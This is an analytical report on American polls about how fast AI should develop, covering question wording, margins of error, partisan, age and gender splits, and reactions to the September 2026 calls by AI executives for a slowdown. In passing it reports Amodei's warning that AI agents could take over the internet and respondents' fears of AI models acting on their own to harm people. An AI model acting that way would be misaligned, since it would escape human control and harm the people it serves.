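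Agreement can be even higher when caution has no stated downside. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems and 6% did not. An off switch is hard to object to, and a "careful" approach has some of the same appeal.

A defender of the Harris and Fox questions can reply that choosing care meant accepting a drawback too. Harris's respondents had to accept delayed breakthroughs, and Fox's voters had to accept slower innovation in May and rank care above a global lead in December. This reply doesn't apply to the Future of Life Institute's ratings, which didn't pair slow development with a competing goal, although respondents did consider the benefits of advanced AI in the same survey.

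Fox's two polls offer a rough test of the criticism that people were mainly avoiding the answer that sounded careless. The rapid option in December did not mention danger and included an aim that many voters share, while the innovation option in May was explicit about greater risk. If the criticism were right, more people should have chosen speed in December, but 19% chose it both times. The test is only suggestive, because other differences between the questions may have offset the effect.

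The two-way format doesn't produce such majorities by itself, either. In the same May poll, Fox asked whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulations with other countries or act independently, again pressing those who said "both" to choose, and voters split 51% to 49%. The large majorities for care must come from the content of the options. Voters may really prefer care, or Fox may have described the alternative in an unappealing way.

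*AI Principles* (2026) gives the case for speed in much more detail. The poll covered 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, and the title of its results file includes the initials FLI, which suggests a link to the Future of Life Institute. Respondents read six pairs of statements, each with a more cautious and a less cautious side. The less cautious statements contained arguments that heavy rules slow innovation, protect established companies and reduce the benefits of AI, and that safety should come from engineering and real-world testing. Across the six pairs, 10% to 16% of respondents agreed more with the less cautious statement, 69% to 80% agreed more with the other, and the rest weren't sure.

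So a reasoned case for speed persuaded few people, but the opposing statements listed many popular protections and mentioned no drawbacks. The 80% came from the last pair, where the cautious statement combined human control, privacy, the protection of children and liability for harm, but didn't mention developing AI more slowly. It drew more support than any of the five narrower statements before it, perhaps because it gave people more reasons to agree.

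Support for a specific restriction was weaker among the same respondents. While 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Only 9% disagreed with the prohibition, but 24% weren't sure, compared with 14% who weren't sure about human control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes similar hesitation in a survey by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Respondents wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far regulation should go.

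## Polls taken around the September 2026 calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI companies said AI development should slow down. Over the next four weeks, CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and two other polls found that 50% and 64% thought AI was moving too fast. Neither figure is much higher than those from earlier in the year, so the calls don't seem to have made the public much more worried. But the polls differ too much to rule out a change of several points. In one of them, voters ranked AI last among 13 issues.

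### What the companies meant by slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. that Saturday. He warned that AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps in as little as six months. By 7 p.m., Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all voiced agreement, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The public had already heard other alarming news about AI that month. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

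Other industry figures objected. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to look after the safety of its own models, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought market forces made new laws unnecessary. David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. President Trump also opposed a slowdown, citing China. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries.

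Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That is a weaker promise than the slowdown in most direction questions, which compare future development with the current speed. If AI would have improved twice as fast next year as this year, and companies held the increase in speed to 50%, Altman's condition would be met even though AI was improving faster than today. That would not satisfy someone who thinks the current pace is too fast.

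### CBS News on slowing and stopping

CBS News published its poll six days after Amodei's essay. According to the title of the accompanying video, most Americans want slower development rather than a stop, so support for a slowdown was probably above half.

Adding "stop" to a poll's answers can change what choosing "slow" means. In Public First's 2023 poll, slowing down was the most cautious of three answers, so people who wanted AI development to end had to choose it. If "stop" is available, some of those people will choose that instead. Slowing down then looks more moderate, and may attract people who would otherwise have chosen the current speed. The share for "slow" could therefore rise or fall without any change in opinion. Readers would have to add the shares for "slow" and "stop" to find out how many people want AI to develop at least somewhat more slowly.

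The preference for slowing over stopping fits what Altman was saying that week, but this doesn't show that he or Amodei influenced anyone. The Sentience Institute's researchers drew much the same conclusion from their 2023 survey, three years before the calls.

Most respondents to the CBS News poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News also found optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs, with more pessimism than optimism overall. Hope for scientific advances may be one reason people didn't want AI development to stop.

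The worry about harmful AI models may not be a reaction to Amodei's warning. In late May, only 22% of YouGov's respondents agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, but harming people is much less extreme than killing everyone, and people can worry about something they consider unlikely. Both results could therefore be accurate without any increase in fear over the summer.

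### AP-NORC's poll of late September

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, starting 12 days after the essay. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. These shares total 99%, so almost everyone answered the question.

The 8% who said "too slow" in the AP-NORC poll is several times the 1% or 2% in the Pew and YouGov polls. One possible reason is that AP-NORC's respondents were judging AI technology in the United States, as Labow reports. A person who fears that China is overtaking America could find American development too slow but AI development as a whole too fast. In January, Fox News also mentioned the United States when it asked voters about the use of AI, and 6% answered "too slowly". Pew and YouGov didn't mention any country. Two polls aren't enough to establish the pattern, and AP-NORC's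 respondents also had two weeks to hear Trump's objection to a slowdown.

The same respondents rated the importance of several goals for the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

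These ratings don't measure support for a slowdown. About 80% of respondents rated human control highly and 64% said AI was developing too fast, so at least roughly 16% rated human control highly without calling the pace too fast. Respondents also rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to decide how much of America's lead over China they would give up for more control. Still, fewer than half gave high priority to Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

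Two thirds of adults (67%) disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and Labow gives his approval as 31%. Since 64% thought AI was developing too fast, at least 31% of the sample (64 + 67 − 100) held that view and also disapproved of his handling. They may not have disapproved because he opposed slowing it down, since many people who dislike a president will disapprove of his record on almost any subject. One respondent, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, did make the connection with regulation, complaining that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She didn't accept competition with China as an excuse.

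### The poll for Alex Bores's organisation

The lowest figure of the month came from a poll for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched in September. Bores, a New York politician, ran unsuccessfully for Congress and was a leading target of the AI industry during his campaign. In *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Bores wants the Democratic Party to agree on a position on AI.

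The poll covered 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said AI was moving too fast. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of sampling error of 2.5 points. Even if weighting made that margin considerably larger, chance could not explain the 14-point gap between this poll and AP-NORC's.

Bores's interests don't explain the gap either, since an organisation that wants politicians to act on AI would presumably prefer a high figure. The number of unsure respondents may matter more. If a quarter of the voters had no opinion, for instance, the half who said "too fast" would make up two thirds of those who had one, which is close to AP-NORC's result. The restriction to registered voters is a less likely explanation, because six in 10 of the registered voters Fox News interviewed in January said that AI use was moving too quickly.

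Gold (2026) published the Bores poll's results in *The public wants a say in AI development* early on 16 September and dated the interviews to that month, so some or all of them may have taken place before Amodei's essay. The poll found worry 14 points lower than AP-NORC did about two weeks later. The gap more likely reflects a difference in how the polls measured opinion than a rise in worry caused by the calls for a slowdown. Pew had already found 63% worried in February, so a real 14-point rise would require worry to have dropped sharply by early September and then returned almost exactly to its February level.

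The organisation was mainly interested in who should decide. Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should determine the future of AI development. This agreement isn't very surprising, since few people would defend the billionaires. Wanting a say also doesn't imply wanting slower AI. A patient hoping for new medicines might want the public to have a say because she would vote for faster development.

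Speaking about politics, Bores told Fortune that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs." The remark also applies to polling, because a sponsor who asks who should control AI can find broad agreement among people who disagree about how fast it should develop.

### Whether the calls moved opinion

Public opinion appears to have hardly moved. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 63% in Pew's poll seven months earlier. Both polls sampled all adults from randomly recruited panels and let people say that the pace was about right, so if the calls had persuaded a large part of the public, AP-NORC would probably have found a noticeably higher share.

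Even with identical questions, though, a small change could easily have gone unnoticed. The margin on the difference between the two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins:

√(1.6² + 2.9²) ≈ 3.3 points

The apparent rise of 1 point is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 4.

A bigger problem is that 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion on the pace. If Pew's unsure respondents had picked an answer, Pew might have found about 71%, which would make AP-NORC's 64% look like a fall of 7 points.

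The apparent change in the share saying "too fast" depends heavily on which earlier poll is compared with AP-NORC's. The next table gives the change from each earlier poll, in percentage points. The Fox News figures are approximate.

| Earlier poll in 2026 | Change in the whole sample | Change among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | +4 | +2 |
| Pew, February | +1 | −11 |
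| *Economist*/YouGov, early May | −7 | −7 |
| *Economist*/YouGov, late May | −1 | −10 |

All of these comparisons are imperfect. Fox asked about the use of AI, YouGov used an opt-in panel, and AP-NORC's reference to the United States may have moved a few people from "too fast" to "too slow". A reader could cite Fox's poll to argue that the calls alarmed the public, or YouGov's early May poll to argue that they reassured it. But none of the four comparisons shows a large increase in worry. If the calls did raise worry by, say, 10 points, differences between the polls must have hidden most of the rise.

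Overall support can also stay flat when changes in opinion cancel out. Amodei's warning may have frightened some people, while the companies' promises to slow down may have reassured others. Republicans may have followed Trump's lead and Democrats may have reacted against it. The gap between the parties was 5 points in late May, according to YouGov (2026), and 22 points in AP-NORC's poll. The larger gap is consistent with the September argument having divided people by party, though the two polls also differ in their questions and samples.

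Attitudes towards AI were already changing before September, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the calls. Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. So even a clear rise in worry between February and late September could have continued an earlier trend.

Pollsters can measure change much better by asking the same people the same questions twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did this with other questions about AI earlier in the year. Its *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,320 adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. Any effect of how the centre recruited respondents, or of who refused, would be nearly the same in both sets of answers.

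Repeated interviews also reduce sampling error. The margin of error was about 3.5 points for the summer survey. If the earlier survey had the same margin and its respondents had been different people, the margin on a change between the two would be 4.9 points. When the same people answer twice, the formula is approximately

margin on the change = margin of one survey × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. It is 0 if the first answer is no guide to the second and 1 if it predicts the second perfectly. With an assumed correlation of 0.6, the margin on the change would be 3.1 points. The centre could also count how many people had moved in each direction, and so detect changes that cancelled out in the topline.

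Both surveys took place before September, so they can't show what effect the calls had. For the summer survey, the centre divided its sample in two and interviewed 652 people in the second half of June and 668 in July. If a pollster had happened to interview one random half of a sample just before 12 September and the other half just after, they could have compared the two. They would still have had trouble separating the effect of Amodei's essay from that of other AI news in those weeks.

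### Last of 13 issues

In the Bores poll, AI came last of 13 issues when voters said which ones they cared about. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, concern about AI ranked eighth of ten issues. The two lists differed, so the results don't show that AI became less important to voters between the polls.

Voters can rank AI last and still consider it important. In Fox's May 2026 poll, as Balara reports, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. Those voters were judging AI regulation by itself and could call many other problems urgent too, whereas in a ranking they would have to compare AI with issues like prices and healthcare. AP-NORC's finding that 8 in 10 consider human control highly important is also compatible with a low ranking, because its respondents were rating priorities within AI policy.

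The low ranking affects how much weight a politician is likely to give to the majority who say AI is developing too fast. A poll question about pace counts mild opinions and serious fears equally, but elections give more weight to people who care enough about an issue to change their vote. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow. If, to use invented figures, 2% of the first group and 10% of the second would switch candidates over the issue, those voters would make up about 1.3% and 0.8% of adults. The 8-to-1 lead in the poll would shrink to less than 2 to 1 among people whose votes depended on the issue.

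Opinions on subjects that people rarely think about may also be easier to change. A voter who has thought little about the speed of AI could tell a pollster it is "too fast" and accept Trump's argument about China a week later. The majority might therefore not survive a long campaign against a slowdown.

Voters also have difficulty acting on the issue when they see little difference between the parties. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Someone who wants slower AI may rank the issue low partly because neither party seems to offer it. Bores evidently sees an opportunity for the Democrats. If one party adopted a clear position on slowing AI down, the issue might matter more to voters, but it might also divide them more sharply by party.

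The ranking may also understate AI's influence on elections, because people can care about AI's effects without thinking of them as an AI issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. If asked to rank national issues, he might well choose jobs or the economy. Opposition to data centres was also prominent in some 2026 midterm races, according to Fortune, and a voter angry about a data centre might consider it a local or environmental issue.

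Some members of Congress acted as if AI mattered more to voters than the ranking suggests. Berkowitz reports that, 51 days before the midterms, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. They may have been responding to the week's news rather than to polls. But if few voters want faster AI and most don't care much either way, supporting restrictions may also have seemed fairly safe.

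## How party, age and use of AI divide the answers

In the polls of 2025 and 2026 that published party figures, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans gave the cautious answer on the speed of AI development. The parties differed by 5 to 9 points until late September 2026, when AP-NORC found a 22-point gap. Polls differ on whether older or younger people are more worried. Women are more likely than men to think AI is developing too fast. It is unclear whether frequent users of AI differ much from everyone else.

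### Democrats and Republicans swap places

In Public First's poll of March 2023, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of slowing AI down. By spring 2025, Democrats were the more cautious party. Vigers and Lall report that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Democrats were also more cautious in the May polls described by YouGov (2026). In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September, Democrats were again more likely to prioritize safety over innovation.

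The table shows the percentage of each party that chose the cautious answer. The last column is the Democratic percentage minus the Republican percentage.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Slow AI down | 29 | 33 | 43 | −14 |
| AIPI, June 2024 | "Careful controlled approach" | 75 | – | 75 | 0 |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules | 88 | 79 | 79 | 9 |
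| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | Too fast | 77 | 69 | 68 | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Too quickly | 71 | 59 | 66 | 5 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety first | 80 | 77 | 73 | 7 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast | 76 | – | 54 | 22 |

The parties were also close in July 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told AIPI that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence. That question was about danger rather than speed, so the answers only roughly indicate each party's views on a slowdown.

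Differences between the questions may explain part of the reversal. Gallup's cautious answer was about government rules, which Democrats tend to support more than Republicans do, while Public First's was only about slowing down. But YouGov's questions about pace didn't mention rules either, and Democrats were still slightly more likely to say AI was advancing too fast.

Another possible reason is the change from a Democratic to a Republican president in January 2025, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party. Pew Research Center found that the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026 among Republicans, but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Democrats who lost confidence in the government could find the same pace of development more alarming than before.

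The parties also diverged in how much they trust companies with AI, so trust in the government can't be the whole explanation. In 2024, about six in ten people in each party lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

### Whether the gap widened in September

For a single party or other group, the margin of sampling error is roughly

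margin for the group = margin for the whole sample / √(group's share of the sample)

If Democrats and Republicans each made up 40% of AP-NORC's sample, the margin of error was about 4.6 points for each party (2.9 / √0.4) and 6.5 points for the gap between them, so the 22-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. YouGov's margin on the gap was nearly 9 points in each poll if each party made up a third of its samples, so the 5-point gap in late May could easily be due to chance.

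The gap averaged 7 points across the two YouGov polls, with a margin of error of about 6 points. AP-NORC's gap was 15 points larger, and the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The "not sure" option doesn't explain the difference either. Among respondents with an opinion in YouGov's late May poll, about 77% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. This 8-point gap is close to the 9 points in early May, when YouGov didn't offer a "not sure" option. Unsure respondents do explain why independents were the least likely to say "too quickly" in late May. About a fifth of independents were unsure, and 75% of the rest said "too quickly", which puts them between the two parties.

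The gap between the parties widened almost entirely because Republican support for a slowdown fell, from 69% of those with an opinion in late May to 54% in AP-NORC's poll. Democratic support stayed at about 77%. This pattern is what we would expect if President Trump's opposition to a slowdown had persuaded some of his supporters.

Republicans could still have been persuaded. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Many didn't know his priorities. While 42% thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves, at least 15% (73 + 42 − 100) did so while believing that Trump put innovation first. These interviews took place more than a week before AP-NORC's, so some Republicans may have learned Trump's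 position in between.

But AP-NORC asked about AI in the United States, and that wording could have produced the same pattern without any influence from Trump. Ortutay and Sanders found Republicans more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries like China is highly important. A Republican thinking about that competition might judge American AI less harshly than AI in general. AP-NORC would have to ask the question with and without the reference to the United States to separate the two explanations.

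Another poll gives some evidence that the wide gap wasn't peculiar to AP-NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This 24-point gap comes from a different panel and a question about risk rather than pace. However, "very serious" is a strong answer, and the parties could differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they think AI is moving too fast.

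In AP-NORC's poll, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the speed of AI development than about control of AI. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans who think the pace is fine may therefore still want strict rules.

### Older people are not always more cautious

The next table shows which age group was more likely to choose the cautious answer.

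| Poll | Cautious answer | Result by age | More cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, May 2025 | Slow development | Gen Z 74%, millennials 63%, Gen X 77%, baby boomers 91% | Mostly older |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development | Under 30 above 65 and over | Younger |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Use of AI too fast | 65 and over above under 30 | Older |
| Pew, February 2026 | Too quickly | 61% to 65% in every group | Little difference |
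| YouGov, early May 2026 | Too fast | Under 30 64%, 65 and over 79% | Older |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Public interest before innovation | Under 30 66%, 65 and over 88% | Older |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast | Under 30 above 60 and over | Younger |

Pew and YouGov may disagree because older people are more often unsure. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report that 8% of adults under 30 and 21% of those aged 65 and over weren't sure how AI would affect society. Suppose the same shares were unsure about the pace, and 63% of each group said "too quickly". Among people with an opinion, 68% of the younger group (63 / 92) and 80% of the older group (63 / 79) would then have said so. YouGov, which didn't offer "don't know" in early May, found 64% and 79%. The difference between young and old could therefore be much the same in both polls,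 but hidden in Pew's by the "not sure" option.

That explanation doesn't work for AP-NORC. Almost everyone answered its question, and Ortutay and Sanders report more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or over. Older people are more likely to be Republicans, but the party gap is too small to reverse the age pattern. If the Republican share were 15 points higher in the older group and the Democratic share 15 points lower, a 22-point party gap would lower that group's "too fast" share by only about 3 points.

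Young people may have become more worried over the summer. Their concern about AI was already growing quickly. In *Fox News Poll*, Balara (2025) reports that the share of voters under 30 who were extremely or very concerned rose by 13 points in the two years to December 2025, compared with 7 points among all voters. But in Pew's February poll, Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were about as likely as those aged 65 and over to say AI was advancing too quickly, even though more of them expected it to be bad for society (48% compared with 35%).

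Fox News polls taken within six weeks of each other found different age patterns on the development of AI and its use. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than the oldest voters to want careful development, but in January they were less likely to think the use of AI was spreading too fast. Young voters may mind the spread of AI less because they use it more and often find it helpful. According to Balara, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use AI monthly. Fox News reports that 45% of voters under 30 felt AI had helped them, while 28% felt it had harmed them.

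Another Fox News question gives little support to the idea that older voters chose the rapid option in December because it was presented as a way to keep the country ahead of China. In May, 54% of voters aged 65 and over wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, compared with 49% of those under 30.

The December result is also weaker evidence than the one from May. A sample of 1,000 voters might include 150 people under 30 and 250 aged 65 and over, so the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The 22-point gap in May is well outside that margin. Balara gives only the direction of the December difference, which could be small enough to be due to chance.

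In Harris's results, caution didn't rise steadily with age, since Gen Z was 11 points more cautious than millennials. Some millennials may hope that AI will help them build their careers, but one poll isn't enough to show that their generation is unusual.

### Women find AI too fast more often than men

Women were consistently more cautious than men. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 14% of women and 23% of men thought the pace was about right. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Similar shares of women (17%) and men (15%) weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 82% of women and 69% of men said "too quickly".

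Fox News found a gender gap in the same direction in both of its winter polls. In December, women were more likely than men to prefer careful development, and mothers more likely than fathers. In January, women were more likely than men to think the use of AI was moving too quickly.

Men and women use chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 47%), but Pew Research Center found that more men use them daily (27%, compared with 20% of women). This difference can't account for the whole gap in opinion. The 7-point difference in daily use could alone produce a gap of at most 7 points, and only if every daily user rejected "too quickly" and everyone else chose it. If daily users were 20 points less likely than others to say "too quickly", it would produce a gap of only 1.4 points.

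Expectations about AI are a more plausible explanation. In the same survey, 22% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on society, compared with 11% of women. People who expect benefits have more reason to be satisfied with rapid progress.

### People who use AI

Pew's report breaks down the answers about pace by age, gender and race, but not by chatbot use or education, so the evidence on whether frequent AI users are more comfortable with the pace is mostly indirect.

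Groups that use chatbots a lot still tend to think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 70% of Asian adults used chatbots, compared with about half or fewer of White, Black and Hispanic adults. Yet about six in ten or more Asian adults said AI was advancing too quickly, as did similar shares of White and Hispanic adults. At least roughly three in ten Asian adults must therefore both use chatbots and hold that view (70 + 60 − 100 = 30).

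The age groups are a less reliable test. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. If users were 20 points less likely than non-users to say AI is advancing too fast, and age made no other difference, the younger group would be about 9 points less likely to say so than the older one. In fact, all age groups were within 4 points of each other. But if many older people were unsure about the pace, the difference among people with an opinion could be larger, and chatbot use could explain part of it.

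Fox's December poll provides firmer evidence about users. Balara reports that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, and only about 20% did not choose careful development. Even if all of that 20% were monthly users, 28 of every 48 monthly users, or 58%, would still have chosen careful development over rapid development.

Gallup's figures also suggest that AI users don't reject safety rules. Vigers and Lall report that 46% of users trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. About 77% of people who trusted AI chose the safety rules, compared with about 81% of everyone else. If trust were the only difference between users and other people, about 79% of users would have chosen the rules.

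None of these figures shows what the heaviest users think. 24% of adults use chatbots daily, and 37% didn't tell Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, so every daily user could be in that 37%. Engineers who work with AI agents all day could have very different opinions from people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month.

### Groups without a clear majority

Among the groups with exact figures from 2025 and 2026, Republicans in AP-NORC's poll had the smallest majority, at 54%. With a margin of error of about 4.6 points, the true share could be slightly below half. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that AI progresses quickly once it gets going and that "the speed doesn't really bother me". She still worried that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections.

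Black adults may also be close to evenly split. Pew Research Center reports that more than half answered "too quickly", with a margin of error of 4.9 points for the group. More Black adults expected AI to be bad for society (35%) than good (15%), but they were also more often unsure about its effect (18%) than White adults (12%), so a small majority on the pace question may partly reflect uncertainty.

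Gold reports that half of all voters in the September poll for Alex Bores's organisation said AI was moving too fast. Groups almost certainly differed in their answers, so some would have been below half. If the parties had been as far apart as in AP-NORC's poll, only about 39% of Republicans would have said "too fast". The same reasoning applies to the 49% reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

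Majorities for caution were more secure when pollsters asked people to weigh speed against safety or care. The lowest support for caution in any group was 63% among millennials in Harris's poll and 66% among voters under 30 in Fox's May poll.

No group in Public First's 2023 poll had a majority for slowing AI development. A new poll with the same options could show whether the Democrats and Republicans who now say AI is developing too fast also want to slow it down.

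## How much of the variation comes from wording, sampling and time

Most of the variation between the polls comes from the questions and answer options. In 2023, the share of people who wanted slower AI or thought it was developing too fast ranged from 33% to 72%, a gap of 39 points. When pollsters in the main polls repeated a question about slowing or restricting AI word for word, the results changed by at most 12 points. The effect of sampling is harder to measure, but the best comparison on pace suggests it is small.

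### The results side by side

The next table groups the main results by kind of question. Two rows add detail to the 2026 figures. YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 adult citizens from 25 to 27 July and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives exact figures for Fox News's January question about the use of AI. Among those with an opinion, 60% said "too quickly", slightly less than the share calculated from Fox's rounded figures.

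All figures are percentages, and a dash means that the pollster did not offer or report the answer.

| Kind | Poll | Cautious answer | Middle | Opposite answer | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | AIMS survey, May–July 2023 | 49 | 30 | 2.5 | 19 |
| Pace | Fox News, January 2026, in RealClearPolling | 59 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Pace | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
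| Pace | The Economist/YouGov, early May 2026 | 71 | 27 | 2 | – |
| Pace | The Economist/YouGov, late May 2026 | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Pace | YouGov, July 2026 | 63 | 24 | 2 | 11 |
| Pace | Poll for Alex Bores's organisation, September 2026 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Pace | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Ortutay and Sanders | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Direction | Public First, March 2023, in AI Impacts | 33 | 39 | 11 | 16 |
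| Direction | AIPI, July 2023, in AI Impacts | 72 | – | 12 | 16 |
| Direction | Verasight, January 2024 | 47 | 29 | 24 | – |
| Direction | AIPI, May 2024 | 83 | – | 17 | – |
| Trade-off | Gallup, April–May 2025 | 80 | – | 9 | 11 |
| Trade-off | Harris, May 2025, in Axios | 77 | – | 23 | – |
| Trade-off | Fox News, December 2025 | 80 | – | 19 | 1 |
| Trade-off | Fox News, May 2026 | 80 | – | 19 | Under 0.5 |
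| Trade-off | AIPI, June 2026, safety review or speed | 69 | – | 19 | 12 |

Support varies most on direction questions, from 33% to 83%, and the two lowest figures come from the two polls with a middle option. It varies least on trade-off questions, from 69% to 80%, although the drawbacks they mention range from delayed breakthroughs to losing a lead over China. Perhaps the drawback matters less than the cautious answer, which always offered safety, care or a job done properly.

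Wording alone could account for most of the 39-point gap in 2023, because support for different cautious answers varied by 33 points within AIPI's July survey.

### What a middle option does

The best way to measure the effect of wording is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question and compares their answers. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many such experiments in the 1970s and described them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they added a middle option, many more people chose it, but the ratio between the opposing sides usually changed little.

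If the same is true of AI, support for slowing in Public First's poll would have been about 62% without the middle option. The middle option would then account for 29 of the 39 points.

Two polls from 2026 suggest a smaller effect. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which covers a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, 9% more good than harm, and 52% equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac University offered no middle option and found 55% for harm, 34% for good and 11% with no answer. If that had been the only difference between the questions, removing the middle option would have moved 16 points to harm, 25 to good and 11 to no answer, so people in the middle would have leaned towards good, the less popular side.

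If Public First's middle group had split in that way, support for slowing would have risen only to about 45%, and the middle option would explain 12 of the 39 points. This estimate is probably too low, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at home may still think AI harms society as much as it helps.

Two questions about regulation allow a cleaner comparison, since both pollsters recruited people at random and interviewed them in February and March 2026. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 13% said yes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, and 26% chose "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Both of those answers imply that the government has done enough, so 34% held that view in Annenberg's survey,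 compared with 13% in Quinnipiac's. Counting everyone who gave Quinnipiac no answer as a "yes" would raise its figure to only 26%.

A middle option attracts people who are undecided, but also some who would have complained if "yes" and "no" had been the only answers. Many people who say AI is moving at "about the right pace" may also hold that view loosely.

Support measured on a scale depends on which points are counted as support. Verasight counted points 5, 6 and 7 of its seven-point scale as support for slowing AI down, which gives 47%. Counting only 6 and 7 would give 33%, the same as Public First's figure, with 54% in the middle and 14% for speeding up. Verasight's respondents had also read an argument for each side, so the match may be a coincidence, but the two polls may be closer than 47% and 33% suggest.

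### Agreement, framing and missing opinions

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, about 60% of one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of another agreed that social conditions were more to blame. These views contradict each other, so at least one of the majorities did not reflect what most people believed.

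The AIMS survey shows the same habit on AI. Of respondents with an opinion, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development and 37% opposed it. Suppose true support is *s* and agreement bias adds the same amount, *b*, to both figures:

*s* + *b* = 71

(100 − *s*) + *b* = 37

Adding the two lines gives 100 + 2*b* = 108, so *b* is 4 and *s* is 67. By this estimate, the bias raised support by 4 points, about half as much as in the crime experiment. The content of a question can also outweigh agreement bias. In AIPI's May 2024 survey, far fewer people agreed with a drastic statement about slowing AI than picked "slower" over "faster".

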